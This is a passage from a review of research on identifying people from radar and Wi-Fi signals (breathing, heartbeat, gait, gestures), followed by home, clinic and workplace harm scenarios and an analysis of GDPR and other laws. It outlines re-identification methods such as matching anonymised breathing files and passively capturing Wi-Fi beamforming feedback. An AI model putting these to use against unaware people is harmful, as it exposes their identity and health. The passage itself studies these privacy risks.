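In *Radar-Based Identification of Individuals Using Heartbeat Features*, Kobayashi and Sakamoto (2026) again studied six people over five days, with the same stricter division of the data. They left out breathing and examined which part of the radar signal helps to identify people. The earlier system processed the echo's strength, or amplitude, together with its phase. Here they also calculated heartbeat features from each separately.

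| Features | Accuracy on one minute |
|---|---|
| Phase alone | 86.00% |
| Amplitude alone | 93.00% |
| Both together, as in the earlier system | 93.33% |
| All three sets combined | 97.67% |

The combined version made 7 errors in 300, compared with 11 for the earlier system that included breathing. On five-second pieces, its accuracy was 91.00%, up from 85.64%. At least for these six people, better use of the heartbeat signal helped more than adding breathing did.

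The result for amplitude is surprising because chest movement appears mainly in the phase. Amplitude varies as the chest's surface tilts and changes shape, and probably also depends on a person's build and posture. Amplitude was more accurate on average, but not for everyone. Participant 2 was easier to identify from phase, with 94% accuracy against 86% from amplitude.

Even if a device deleted the phase to hide someone's breathing and heartbeat, a service could still have picked the right person in 93% of this experiment's recordings from the changing strength of the echo alone. The experiment measured strength 100 times a second, though, and a device that reported it once a second would reveal much less.

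### Networks that find their own features

Kobayashi's team decided in advance what to measure. A deep neural network can instead take nearly unprocessed radar data and learn useful features from it during training. One example is *MN-UIV* (Zhao, Ma and Wang, 2024), which verifies identity with mmWave radar.

Many of these networks treat the recording as an image, with distance along one side and time along the other. The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter gives a high value wherever the image matches its pattern, such as a sudden change in echo strength. Later layers combine these matches into larger patterns, and the last layer gives a score for each possible answer. The weights start out random. During training, the software repeatedly compares the scores with the correct answer and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error.

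In *Radar Recorded Child Vital Sign Public Dataset*, Yoo, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) used this method to estimate age rather than identity. They recorded 50 children under 13 with a 60 GHz radar and turned 30 seconds of each child's data into an image. They then trained GoogLeNet, a network Google developed for classifying photographs, on 40 of the children and tested it on the other ten. It distinguished children under six from older ones with 96.25% accuracy, but was less accurate with three or four age groups.

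The experiment also illustrates a weakness of the method. To keep the younger children still, the researchers put those under six in car seats, while older children sat on ordinary chairs. Six was also the boundary between the two age groups, so the network may have learned to sort the children by detecting the car seat, without using their breathing or heartbeat. Yoo and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the smaller number of groups, which may be part of the reason.

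A network that recognises people can have the same problem. If each person always sits in a particular chair during the recordings, the network can learn to distinguish the chairs instead of the people. Hand-made features reduce this risk because researchers know what they measure, but they do not remove it, as the unclear role of echo strength shows. Researchers usually check for the problem by testing the network on recordings from another day and another room.

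Learned features also need more data, and most radar datasets are small. In the five-day experiment, the small neural network was the least accurate of the three classifiers on heartbeat features, at 88.00% compared with 93.33% for the support vector machine. A deep network has many more weights to adjust, so it would probably need recordings of far more people, or of the same people over many more days.

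### Recognition from data sent for another purpose

Kobayashi's team recorded its six volunteers to recognise them. Ahmed and colleagues instead tested whether a company's server could identify users from radar data it receives for a harmless task, such as recognising hand gestures. As a defence, they propose encrypting the data before it leaves the home.

Their first attack needs no names and no training. The server calculates the same features for every recording and rescales each feature so that all of them have a similar range. It then treats each recording's features as an arrow and measures the angle between every two arrows:

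cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists of features, a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists when each is treated as an arrow. Two arrows that point the same way have a distance of 0, and two at right angles have a distance of 1. The server classifies recordings with a small distance as probably coming from the same person.

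Ahmed and colleagues measure success by AUC, the probability that a random pair from the same person looks more alike than a random pair from two different people. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The attack reached 0.981 on Yoo and colleagues' recordings of 50 children and 0.876 on a dataset of hand gestures.

An AUC of 0.981 is high, but for a typical recording, about 1.9% of recordings from other people would still look more similar than the true match. The AUC is therefore not the share of recordings that the server matches correctly. With one recording per person, about one of 49 other children would look more similar than the true match, as would about 19,000 of a million customers if they differed from each other as much as these children did. Adults might be harder to separate, since the children ranged from babies to twelve-year-olds and babies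 breathe much faster.

The children's dataset contains one radar file per child, and Ahmed and colleagues count 50 recordings for 50 children. Two samples from the same child must therefore be parts of one recording, made in the same seat at the same distance from the radar. The children under six were also in car seats, which could help to separate them from the older ones. The attack therefore shows that a server could reassemble pieces of one sitting after someone had shuffled them and removed the names, but not that it could link recordings made on different days.

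For the second attack, Ahmed and colleagues calculated 186 features from the raw gesture data and trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the features. This attack needs recordings labelled with people's names, but a company with user accounts would often have them.

When the researchers trained the software on the first 70% of the data and tested it on the remaining 30%, which they describe as a within-session test, it identified the 12 users with 99.9% accuracy. In a harder test, they trained it on some types of gesture and tested it on others, and accuracy fell to 78.6%. Random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time.

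The second figure is more informative because the software had to recognise people from movements it had not seen them make. The identifying information may have come from their build, their position or the way they move. *Complying with the EU AI Act (2025)*, which describes the dataset, notes that some people may gesture more from the wrist and others with the whole arm. Breathing probably contributed little, because each sample lasts about three seconds, often less than one breath, and a moving arm shifts the signal far more than the chest does.

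It is unclear whether the gestures used for training and testing came from the same sittings. Seifi's *60 GHz FMCW Radar Gesture Dataset* labels each file with the gesture, room, person and sample number, but gives no dates. The original eight people made gestures across six rooms, including a kitchen and a library. Four more people joined later, and all their ordinary gestures come from one meeting room. If some people's recordings came mostly from one room or one afternoon, the software could identify them partly by the surroundings, even when the gesture changed.

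The dataset is also uneven. It contains 25,000 gestures, and Ahmed and colleagues used 12,000 ordinary gestures from one person in a separate test of gesture recognition. If the identification test kept these proportions, software that always named that person would be right about 48% of the time. The 78.6% accuracy would still be well above guessing, but the margin would be much smaller than it is over the 8.3% figure.

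A stricter test would be to train the software in some rooms and test it in another. Ahmed and colleagues did this for gesture recognition, leaving out one room at a time, but they did not report such a test for identifying people.

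## Recognition from walking, gestures and Wi-Fi signals

Besides breathing, a home radar facing a sofa records how someone walks into the room, sits down and lies back. These movements depend on height, build and habit, so software can use them to recognise people. Ahmed and colleagues identified people from gesture recordings in which breathing probably played little part. Ordinary Wi-Fi equipment picks up some of the same information.

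A system can also combine these cues. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes *MN-UIV*, a 2024 identity system that uses two radars to combine a person's changing posture with their vital signs. Movement helps most while people are active and breathing helps most while they sit still, so a radar that uses both has fewer periods when it can't identify someone.

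### From echoes to a point cloud

To measure breathing, software follows the phase in one range bin. To follow a whole body, it turns the same raw radar data into a point cloud, a set of reflecting points that each have a position in the room and a speed towards or away from the radar. This takes four steps:

1. The software sorts the echoes by distance into range bins, as it does for breathing.
2. It compares the phase of successive chirps to find the speed of each reflection.
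3. It compares the phase at neighbouring antennas to find the direction, because an echo from the side reaches one antenna slightly before the next.
4. It removes echoes from things that are not moving and keeps only the points that clearly stand out from the background.

The formula for speed is

v = λ × Δφ / 4πT

where λ is the wavelength, Δφ is the change of phase between two chirps and T is the time between them. At 79 GHz, someone who approaches at 1 metre per second moves 0.16 millimetres in the 162 microseconds between two chirps, which turns the phase by about 31 degrees. A swinging foot moves faster than the torso, so its points have different speeds, and the pattern of speeds changes with every step.

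### Early systems that recognised walkers

*mID* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2019) was the first system to identify people from mmWave point clouds. It groups nearby points into clusters and treats each cluster as a possible person. It gives height differences less weight than horizontal ones, because a standing person's points spread out from head to foot. It then links the clusters over time to trace each person's path through the room.

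To identify a walker, the software draws a box around the walker's points and divides it into 16,000 cells, each either occupied or empty. A tall person fills higher cells than a short one, so a single box contains some information about build. The software passes two seconds of these boxes to a recurrent neural network, which processes them in order and keeps a running summary. This means the network can also learn how the pattern changes as the person walks.

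Twelve people each walked around a room at random for ten minutes, and the network identified them with 89% accuracy, compared with 8.3% for guessing. With six people or fewer, accuracy reached 95%. Each person's data came from a single walk, so the experiment did not test whether the system would recognise them on another day. Zhao and colleagues call gait and body shape "weak biometrics" that could become ambiguous in larger groups.

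They also tested whether the radar could work from inside furniture. Sheets of foam, plastic and wood about 3 millimetres thick changed the number of points by less than 1%. They report the same for aluminium, which is surprising because metal normally blocks these waves.

*Learning Longterm Representations for Person Re-Identification Using Radio Signals* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2020) tackles the harder task of matching people who were not in the training data. Its system, RF-ReID, uses longer waves than mmWave radar, at 5.4 to 7.2 GHz. At these wavelengths the body reflects like a mirror, so at any moment the receiver gets echoes only from the parts facing it. The software therefore combines the echoes within each three-second segment of a recording to build up the person's shape, then combines the segments to capture their walking style.

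Researchers recorded 100 people at five places on a university campus over 15 days. They trained the software on 60 people and tested it on the other 40. For each of the 40, they took one recording and ranked all the others by similarity to it. The most similar recording came from the right person 82.1% of the time (the Rank-1 accuracy), compared with about 2.5% for guessing. A video system tested on the same people reached 69.2%, partly because it relied on clothes, which people changed. Although the recordings span 15 days, some matches may have been between recordings from the same day.

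The researchers repeated the test in the homes of people with Parkinson's disease. Rank-1 accuracy was 74.6% among the 12 residents of six homes that were not in the software's training data. The researchers suggest that recognition was harder in the homes partly because a patient's walk can change during the day as medication wears off.

This project also found that the network learned shortcuts. People usually enter their own offices, so a network can learn to recognise the office instead of the person. To prevent this, Fan and colleagues trained a second network to guess where each recording was made, and adjusted the first network so that the second would fail. This raised Rank-1 accuracy on the campus from 74.2% to 82.1%.

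### People behind obstacles, and strangers

Radar waves pass through many materials that would hide a person from a camera. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) at the Harbin Institute of Technology in China, in *Open-Set Occluded Person Identification With mmWave Radar*, used a 60 GHz radar to record 23 people walking behind a poster board, a rack of clothes or a potted plant, or with nothing in the way. Each person walked for four minutes in each condition.

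The researchers measured success by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the software misses a person or gives their name to someone else. The average score was 0.93. It was 0.97 with no obstacle, 0.96 behind the poster board, and 0.89 behind the clothes and the plant. The poster board hid people completely from the camera but hardly affected the radar.

The score rose from 0.77 with one second of walking to 0.93 with three seconds, and improved more slowly with longer recordings. But the training and test data came from the same four-minute walks, so the scores may depend on details of those walks, such as the person's clothes.

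The same project also tested open-set identification, in which the software must detect when someone is not on file. For each known person, the software calculates the centre of their training examples and learns how far their recordings usually fall from it. A new recording unusually far from every centre probably belongs to a stranger. The software also reports a stranger if its best match has a probability below 0.4.

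The researchers trained it on 11 people and added different numbers of strangers to the test. They describe the difficulty by a measure called openness:

openness = 1 − √(2K / (K + N))

where K is the number of known people and N is the number of people in the test, including strangers. The F1 score stayed above 0.8 while openness was below 14.36%, which corresponds to at most seven strangers alongside the 11 known people. In a home, this would let a system separate the residents from most visitors, though some visitors would still get a resident's name.

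### Gestures

People also differ in how they move their hands. *GesturePrint* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared two people of similar height and weight making the same American Sign Language signs. One person's point cloud spread less from side to side because their movements were smaller. Arm length, speed and unconscious habits also change the cloud.

Their software first recognises the gesture, then uses a network trained on that gesture to identify the person. With 17 people and 15 signs, it identified the right person 99.78% of the time in a meeting room and 99.26% in an office, compared with 5.9% for guessing. Each network only has to identify people from the gesture it was trained on, whereas Ahmed and colleagues' software was much less accurate with unfamiliar gestures.

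### Seven everyday activities

Most movement at home consists of short, ordinary actions, such as taking a few steps, sitting down or getting up, rather than long walks or deliberate gestures. In *Beyond Gait* (September 2026), Wang, Han and colleagues at the University of Ottawa tested whether these movements also identify people.

Eleven volunteers, six men and five women, followed three scripts 50 times each in a conference room. They wandered about, walked to a chair and sat down, or walked to a bed or sofa and lay down. A 60 GHz radar recorded them from a height of about 1.5 metres. The researchers collected the data over several days and had the volunteers change their outer clothes.

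The radar measured each person coarsely. Its range bins were 8.4 centimetres deep, and it could separate two directions only if they were about 29 degrees apart. At 3 metres, this means two parts of the body at the same distance and speed had to be about 1.5 metres apart to be told apart.

The researchers cut the recordings into clips of 20 frames, or about 1.1 seconds, and kept 50 clips of each activity for each person. They shifted every cloud so that its centre lay at the same point on the floor, which stopped the software from using a person's position in the room. They left the heights unchanged because they give a clue to body size.

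Their network has two parts. One merges all 20 frames into a single cloud, which emphasises body shape, and the other processes the frames in order, which emphasises movement. The first part alone identified people with 67.1% accuracy, the second alone with 69.6%, and both together with 70.2%. These figures do not cleanly separate body shape from movement, because the merged cloud still includes the speed of each point and each frame still shows some of the body's shape.

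For closed-set identification, the researchers split each person's 50 clips of an activity into five consecutive blocks, trained on four and tested on the fifth. They repeated this until each block had been the test block once. Guessing would be right 9.1% of the time.

| Activity | Accuracy when the software is told the activity |
|---|---|
| Lying down from sitting | 80.8% |
| Sitting up from lying | 74.6% |
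| Standing up | 71.7% |
| Sitting down | 69.8% |
| Sitting | 67.2% |
| Lying | 64.7% |
| Standing or walking | 62.5% |
| Average | 70.2% |

The network did best when people moved their whole body from one posture to another and worst when they walked, although researchers have studied walking most. In a small room people stop and turn often, so two one-second clips of the same person walking may have little in common. On a public dataset of people walking, the same network reached 81.1%.

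A real system would have to detect the activity automatically. A separate network classified the activity with 95.7% accuracy for people it had not seen before, then passed each clip to one of seven identity networks, each trained on a single activity. Together they identified people with 68.0% accuracy. A single identity network trained on all seven activities reached only 62.1%, probably because it also had to handle the large differences between sitting, walking and lying.

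These results are for single clips of about a second, and a home radar would record many in an evening. If the errors varied from clip to clip, a system could combine the clips and identify people more accurately, as the Harbin system did with longer walks. But the volunteers followed a script in front of a radar that never moved, which probably made the task easier than it would be in a home.

The Ottawa team then trained the network on nine people and tested it on the other two, and repeated this with six different pairs. Without further training, the software stored 80% of the two new people's clips under their names and compared the remaining clips with the stored ones. The most similar stored clip came from the right person 82.1% of the time. The mean average precision, which also reflects how highly the person's other clips rank, was 75.4%.

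RF-ReID also had a Rank-1 accuracy of 82.1%, but it had to choose among 40 people. The Ottawa software chose between only two, so guessing would be right about half the time. Its results also varied a lot between pairs, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. The Ottawa test shows that the network learned features that carry over to new people, but not that it could find one person among many.

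### When the person stops moving

The Ottawa software subtracts the average of each group of chirps to remove reflections from walls and furniture, which also removes anyone who is completely still. The clips labelled "sitting" and "lying" therefore mostly record the small movements of people settling into position.

This software cannot distinguish a breathing chest from a stationary object by its speed. The radar separates speeds that differ by at least about 9 centimetres per second, and even in a deep breath the chest moves at only about 1.2 centimetres per second.

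The raw data still contain the breathing, though. The radar produced a frame every 55 milliseconds, frequently enough for different software to unwrap the phase and, in principle, recover the respiratory waveform. A company that receives the raw data could recognise someone as they sit down and then check the match against their breathing, but it probably could not do the breathing check with only the point cloud.

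### How Wi-Fi reveals people

A Wi-Fi signal spreads its data over many slightly different frequencies, called subcarriers. Each transmission starts with a fixed pattern that is stored in the receiver. The receiver compares the pattern that arrives with the original to calculate how the room has changed the strength and phase of each subcarrier. It uses these measurements, called channel state information (CSI), to correct errors, but they also change when a person walks through the signal.

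CSI normally stays inside the network chip. To extract it, an observer needs modified chip software, which exists for only a few models. The observer also has to put the receiver in the right place, because the receiver measures only the path between itself and the router.

Newer Wi-Fi equipment exposes similar information more easily. Since Wi-Fi 5, routers with several antennas can aim their signal at a particular device, which is called beamforming. To find the signal's path to the device, the router sends a test transmission. The device measures the CSI, compresses it into a set of angles and sends these back unencrypted as beamforming feedback.

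Anyone within range can record the feedback with an ordinary Wi-Fi card, without the network's password. One receiver can collect feedback from every device on the network, and each device's feedback describes a different path through the home. The compression does not necessarily protect much, since *Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security* (2026) gives a formula that reconstructs the CSI from the feedback of single-antenna devices. According to *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025), researchers have already used feedback to identify users, recognise gestures and locate people.

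### The Karlsruhe experiment

Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) recorded 197 people walking through a Wi-Fi field at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, and presented the results in *BFId* at the ACM CCS security conference. Technical problems reduced the usable data to 161 people for beamforming feedback and 170 for CSI. The participants were mostly young (average age 23) and agreed not to wear baggy clothes, skirts or heeled shoes, which might have hidden their gait. The information sheet told them that the researchers would record biometric data, which EU law specially protects.

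The researchers placed antennas in four positions, including one in a neighbouring room. Each person walked normally 40 times, and 20 times in each of four other ways: quickly, with a backpack, carrying a crate and through a turnstile. A normal walk lasted about four seconds and produced about 40 feedback reports. The researchers trained a recurrent network on 80% of the normal walks and tested it on the rest, using five different splits in turn.

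The network identified the person from beamforming feedback with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 0.6% for guessing. The same kind of network reached 82.4% with CSI. This is surprising, because feedback is a compressed form of CSI and arrived only about 10 times a second, compared with 285 for CSI. Todt and colleagues suggest that the compression may remove noise, and that the feedback may contain more spatial detail. However, a method that other researchers had designed specifically for CSI did about as well on the same CSI recordings as the network did on feedback.

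Without retraining, the feedback network reliably identified people carrying a backpack or a crate, and did somewhat worse when they walked fast or through the turnstile. Accuracy stayed above 90% when the network was trained on only a fifth of the normal walks, about eight per person. Removing many of the reports also made little difference, so a router that asked for feedback less often would offer little protection.

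Recognition failed when the receiving antennas were in a different place. After training on one position, accuracy at the other positions was below 5%, except between two sets of antennas that differed only in height, where it was just over 25%. An observer would therefore do best to use feedback from devices that are rarely moved, such as a television or a printer, and would have to collect new training data if someone moved them.

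To check that the network had not simply learned the conditions in the room at the time, the researchers tested it on recordings of the empty room made between participants. If it had relied on those conditions, it should have named the person recorded just before or just after. One of its top two guesses was right only 2.3% of the time, close to the 1.2% expected by chance.

That test rules out some session effects but not all. Each person's training and test walks came from the same visit of up to an hour, presumably in the same clothes and shoes, and an empty-room test cannot detect the effects of either. The 99.5% result therefore does not show that the system would recognise someone a month later, and the researchers list long-term robustness as an open question.

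The network also works only for people already enrolled. The test was closed-set, so the network would identify a stranger as one of the 161 participants. To enrol someone, an observer needs labelled recordings of them. Todt and colleagues point out that the label could be the hardware address of the person's phone. An observer could train the network on days when the person carries the phone and recognise them on a day when they leave it at home.

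### What an observer needs

An observer using radar must either install one or get data from a radar already in the home, for example as the company that runs it, whereas collecting Wi-Fi beamforming feedback requires only a Wi-Fi device nearby.

| | mmWave radar | Wi-Fi CSI | Wi-Fi beamforming feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A radar, or data from one | One of a few Wi-Fi cards with modified software | Most Wi-Fi cards |
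| Where it must be | Within several metres of the person | Where the signal path crosses the person's surroundings | Anywhere in range of the network |
| Network password | Not needed to operate a separate radar | Not needed | Not needed |
| Person sitting still | Respiratory waveform and heartbeat, which can identify them | Identification in small experiments | Breathing rate; identification untested |

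A 2023 study cited by Todt and colleagues found that over half of the Wi-Fi devices in use supported beamforming feedback, while fewer than 6% allowed CSI extraction.

Radar is better than Wi-Fi at telling apart people in the same room. Its range bins and antennas separate the echoes of two people in different parts of a room, and mID, a system built at Oxford, tracked and identified two people walking at once. A Wi-Fi measurement combines the effects of everyone near the signal's path, and the Karlsruhe researchers did not report a test with several people in the room.

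The difference is greatest for someone sitting still. Chest movement shifts the phase of Wi-Fi's longer waves much less than that of mmWave radar, so noise hides more of the shape of each breath. Earlier Wi-Fi systems have nevertheless identified people who were not walking. Todt and colleagues list one that used CSI to identify 32 standing people with 92% accuracy, and another that identified nine sitting people with 98.2% accuracy. These groups were small, and the software may have recognised people by how their bodies blocked the signal rather than by their breathing.

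Researchers have measured a person's breathing rate from as few as five beamforming feedback reports a second. Ten reports a second would give about 40 points for a four-second breath, enough to draw its outline if each report is precise enough. But the devices round the angles before sending them, which may erase much of a movement of a few millimetres. The Karlsruhe experiment tested only walking, so it does not show whether an observer could use feedback to recognise someone asleep or sitting quietly.

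## Harms in homes and clinics, and what privacy law covers

A recording of someone's breathing does not include a name, but three things make the person easier to identify in homes and clinics. A household has only a few members to choose from. A company or hospital may hold another recording of the same person under their name. A timetable of beds, shifts or appointments can show who was in front of the radar without any analysis of the breathing.

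| Route to a name | Who could use it | What they need | What the person may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short list of household members | The sensor's manufacturer; a partner or relative with access to the account | The names, and a few nights when it is clear who was at home | Privacy about who sleeps where, when and with whom |
| A named recording held elsewhere | The manufacturer; a hospital; an insurer or researcher who obtains both files | Two recordings of similar quality and software to compare them | Health facts in the unnamed file; anonymity as a research participant |
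| A timetable | Ward or care-home staff; an employer; anyone who knows when the person was there | Times or places attached to the recordings | Health facts; a record of movements at work |

Researchers have tested the matching step on volunteers and published datasets, and one project has followed workers in real workplaces. The home and clinic cases below are hypothetical and combine steps that researchers have mostly tested one at a time and on small groups of people.

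### Who slept in which bed

Suppose Anna and Ben keep a radar beside their bed to track their sleep and raise an alarm if one of them falls. Their son Carl has another radar in his room. The manufacturer stores each night's breathing waveforms under a device number, and the account is in Anna's name.

The manufacturer could sort the nights into groups with similar breathing without names or training. Three groups can be matched to three names in six ways. A night when only Ben was at home would show which group is his, leaving two possible matches, and a night when only Anna was at home would then settle the rest. Phone locations or a shared calendar would reveal such nights.

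The software would not have to be very accurate, because it could combine guesses from hundreds of minutes each night. Suppose it can tell Anna from Ben 70% of the time from one minute of breathing. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over nine minutes would be right about 90% of the time. Real errors come in runs, since a sleeper may lie in the same awkward position for an hour, so the gain would be smaller. Kobayashi and colleagues' software could not tell two people apart when they sat side-on to the radar.

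A radar that faces several people, such as a couple in bed, receives a mixture of their breathing patterns, and Islam describes separating them as a continuing challenge. A radar at the foot of the bed is about equally far from both sleepers, so their echoes may share a range bin. A radar at the side has a better chance of separating them.

If the matching worked, the manufacturer would know which nights Ben spent elsewhere and when someone other than the three was in Anna's bed. It could also link the health information in each waveform, such as pauses in breathing, to the right person. Anna accepted the terms when she set up the device, but Ben may never have seen them, and a guest certainly hasn't.

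Errors could also cause harm. Software that has learned only one of a resident's resting breathing patterns could mistake them for a stranger. If that happened on one night in fifty, the system would falsely report a stranger about seven times a year.

A suspicious partner who lives in the same flat and has the login already knows whose sleep is being recorded, so they don't need to identify anyone from their breathing. The recorded bedtimes alone can indicate when that person came home. Processing the raw data on the device, as Google's Nest Hub does, limits what the manufacturer can do with the waveform but doesn't prevent this kind of monitoring.

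The same applies to care for older people, where Islam sees one of the technology's main benefits, because a radar can monitor someone who lives alone without attaching anything to their body. A daughter who installs a fall sensor for her mother gets an alarm if her mother falls, but she also learns when her mother gets up at night and whether anyone stayed over. If the sensor is a condition for staying out of a care home, the mother has little freedom to refuse it. A visiting carer has no say either, though the data could show the agency how long each visit lasted.

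### "Anonymous" recordings from a sleep clinic

Suppose a sleep clinic publishes one night of breathing recordings from each of 200 patients, with names removed, so that researchers can develop better ways to detect apnoea. A company that sells bedside sensors has breathing recordings from 1,000 customers, stored with their names, and five of those customers also attended the clinic.

Ahmed and colleagues' attack on the recordings of 50 children had an AUC of 0.981. If the similarity scores for genuine pairs and for other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, software this accurate could accept about 73% of genuine pairs while wrongly accepting 1% of the others. With 200,000 pairs to compare, the company would get about 2,000 false matches and three or four genuine ones. It couldn't tell them apart, so an attempt to name everyone in the set would fail.

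An attempt to find one particular person is much more likely to succeed. Suppose an insurer has a named recording of Ben, who has applied for cover, and knows that he attended the clinic. It has only 200 comparisons to make. On average, it would get about two false matches, and there is a 73% chance that Ben's file would also match. If the published files also give age and sex, which a clinic has good reason to include, the insurer could probably rule out the false matches, because most strangers differ from Ben in one or the other.

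These figures overstate how well the attacker would do. The children's result came from segments of a single session, whereas the insurer would have to match recordings made on different days by different radars, so 73% is not a reliable estimate for a real clinic. The calculation does show that the risk to a patient depends heavily on how much the attacker already knows, and much less on the size of the published set.

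Someone who knows when or where a patient was recorded could identify the patient's file without using software. If the files carry dates, or if the clinic numbered them in order, a neighbour who knows that Ben went in on the first Tuesday in March can pick out his file. On a hospital ward, someone with the bed plan can tell whom the radar above bed 4 recorded. Distorting the waveform would not prevent this, because the attacker never looks at it.

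Identifying the patient would reveal the diagnosis attached to the file and the fact that they had been treated at all. The clinic could delete its copy later, but not the copies that others had downloaded. Later software may also infer more from the waveform, such as the patient's mood, which someone who agreed to share it for research on apnoea could not have known. Small children's breathing changes so much as they grow that the published curves of the fifty children studied by Yoo and colleagues are unlikely to identify them as adults.

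### Following workers

The clearest case of radar recognising people outside a laboratory comes from a project meant to protect workers' health. Stone-cutting produces fine dust that damages the lungs, and how much a worker breathes in depends on where he is and what he is doing. Wearable dust sensors are uncomfortable, and workers often resist cameras, so *MIRO* (Halder, Sen and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed dust sensors with several mmWave radars that keep track of each worker.

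Each radar assigns its own number to a worker, so one man in the area where two radars overlap looks like two people. The same movement also looks different from another angle. The researchers trained a network to convert the movement pattern that one radar records into the pattern a second radar would have recorded. The software then compares the converted pattern with the second radar's real one and merges the numbers if the two patterns match.

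In the laboratory, three volunteers imitated chipping, grinding and polishing, and the system told the volunteers apart with an F1 score of up to 90.4%, though a group of three is a modest test. The researchers then installed it at an open-air marble yard, a partly mechanised stone factory and an indoor construction site to estimate each worker's exposure to dust.

Halder and colleagues call the system privacy-preserving because it uses no images and workers wear no devices. It identifies workers by movement, not breathing, and labels them with numbers instead of names. But an employer who wants to protect a particular man from dust has to know which number is his. That is easy to work out in a yard where, as the researchers note, workers usually keep to fixed task areas. The employer can then also see when he left his place and how long he spent at the grinder, and could use that record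 to move him to cleaner work or to contest his claim for lung disease.

### Is radar more private than a camera?

Many radar researchers present privacy as a reason to prefer their sensor. Islam prefers radar to cameras for measuring vital signs partly because radar takes no images, and lists privacy as the camera's disadvantage. Halder and colleagues write that mmWave radar "inherently preserves privacy".

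A radar recording of breathing exposes less than a bedroom video, which shows faces and naked bodies and may let anyone who sees it recognise the people in it. The breathing waveform means nothing to a casual viewer. To learn whose it was, a thief would need software and another recording labelled with the person's name, and even then would have no picture to embarrass them with.

By contrast, several studies that tried to identify people succeeded. Ahmed and colleagues used gesture recordings, and Todt and colleagues used Wi-Fi signals that every modern router produces. Fan and colleagues' radio system identified people better than video of the same people did. It used walking and body shape, so the comparison does not carry over to breathing, but the result rules out the general claim that a sensor without pictures cannot recognise anyone.

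Islam's article recommending radar for privacy also describes attempts to recognise people by their breathing, including an initial study of more than twenty people, and offers this as a less intrusive alternative to facial recognition. Islam raises the problem that someone might fool such a system by feeding it false data, but does not discuss the system recognising people who never asked it to. *Breath as a biomarker* (Wakili, Asaju and Jung, 2025), a survey that concentrates on Wi-Fi and sound, likewise lists identifying users as an application of breath sensing and data privacy as one of its main challenges.

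People who disagree about whether radar protects privacy mean different things by the word. Radar hides a person's appearance from anyone who sees the data better than a camera does, but it does not reliably hide their identity from whoever stores the data and has something to compare it with. Radar is also harder to notice and avoid. People know roughly what a camera can see and can turn it to the wall, whereas a radar works in the dark, through a blanket and from inside a piece of furniture. A buyer who reads only "no camera" in a product description learns none of this.

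### How five laws treat the same minute of breathing

Whether the law protects a breathing recording depends on the country or state, and often on what the holder does with it.

| Law | Recording used only for a breathing rate or alarm | Same recording used to recognise the person |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Personal data if someone could reasonably identify the person; health data if it reveals their state of health | Also specially protected biometric data |
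| AI Act (EU) | Usually outside the rules on biometric systems | High-risk if the system picks people out of a database without their active involvement |
| HIPAA (US) | Protected while a clinic holds it as a patient's record | A clinic that knows this is possible cannot treat the recording as de-identified |
| Biometric Information Privacy Act (Illinois) | Not covered | Not covered |
| My Health My Data Act (Washington State) | Consumer health data | Consumer health data, and also biometric data |

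### European data protection law

The EU's main data protection law, the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016, on EUR-Lex), applies to information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Under Recital 26, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the holder or anyone else is "reasonably likely" to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology. The law still covers data in which a code replaces the name if additional information could link the code back to the person. So Anna's manufacturer holds personal data, because it also has the account list.

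The clinic's published files are a harder case because their legal status can change. If nobody could match them to patients at a reasonable cost, they are anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to them. But recital 26 also refers to technological developments, so files that were anonymous when released could become personal data once better software appears or a sensor company collects many named recordings. By then, the clinic would have no control over the copies.

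Article 9 gives some kinds of personal data stronger protection by prohibiting their use unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or medical care. Breathing data could fall under two of these protected kinds of data.

Article 4 of the GDPR defines health data as personal data that reveal information about a person's health status. A clinic's recordings clearly qualify, and a sleep tracker's report of pauses in breathing very likely does too. Data from a sensor that only checks whether a room is occupied are a less clear case, because the manufacturer may hold the radar signal's phase without ever computing a breathing waveform from it.

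The other is biometric data, which Article 4 defines as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. PANELFIT's *Biometric data*, a set of guidelines for researchers, divides this definition into four criteria, one of which is that technical processing must extract the information from its raw source. The lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)* gives heart rhythm as an example of a physiological characteristic and gait as a behavioural one. Breathing is also such a characteristic, but in Helbing's reading it becomes biometric data only when someone processes it to identify or authenticate a person.

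Article 9 of the GDPR covers biometric data used "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". Recital 51 likewise treats an ordinary photograph of a face as biometric data only when someone runs facial recognition software on it.

Under a definition of this kind, a file's legal status can change even if its contents do not. If the manufacturer only computes Ben's breathing rate from a waveform, the waveform is not biometric data in the protected sense, but it becomes so when the manufacturer runs a recogniser on it. The manufacturer would have to inform Ben before using his data for this new purpose, and would need an exception under Article 9, most likely his explicit consent. Ben would not notice the change, and it is very difficult for him to check whether the manufacturer has complied.

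For breathing, the health category fills much of this gap, because it protects the waveform even before anyone tries to identify the person. Walking patterns are less protected, because a recording of how someone crosses a room usually reveals little about their health. Until someone tries to recognise the walker, the recording may be only ordinary personal data.

The GDPR also affects the other people in the earlier cases:

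- A partner who reads the sleep app probably falls outside it, because Article 2 exempts purely personal or household activity. Recital 18 keeps the company that supplies the device inside. Other laws, such as those against stalking, may apply to the partner.
- Consent has to come from the person whose data it is. Anna's click during set-up does not cover Ben or a guest.
- Recital 54 states that when authorities use health data for public health without consent, the data should not end up being used for other purposes by employers, insurers or banks.
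- A research participant who wants to see or delete their file may find that the institute cannot tell which file it is. Article 11 then suspends several of their rights unless they supply information that identifies them. In principle that could be a fresh recording of their breathing, and supplying it would remove their anonymity.

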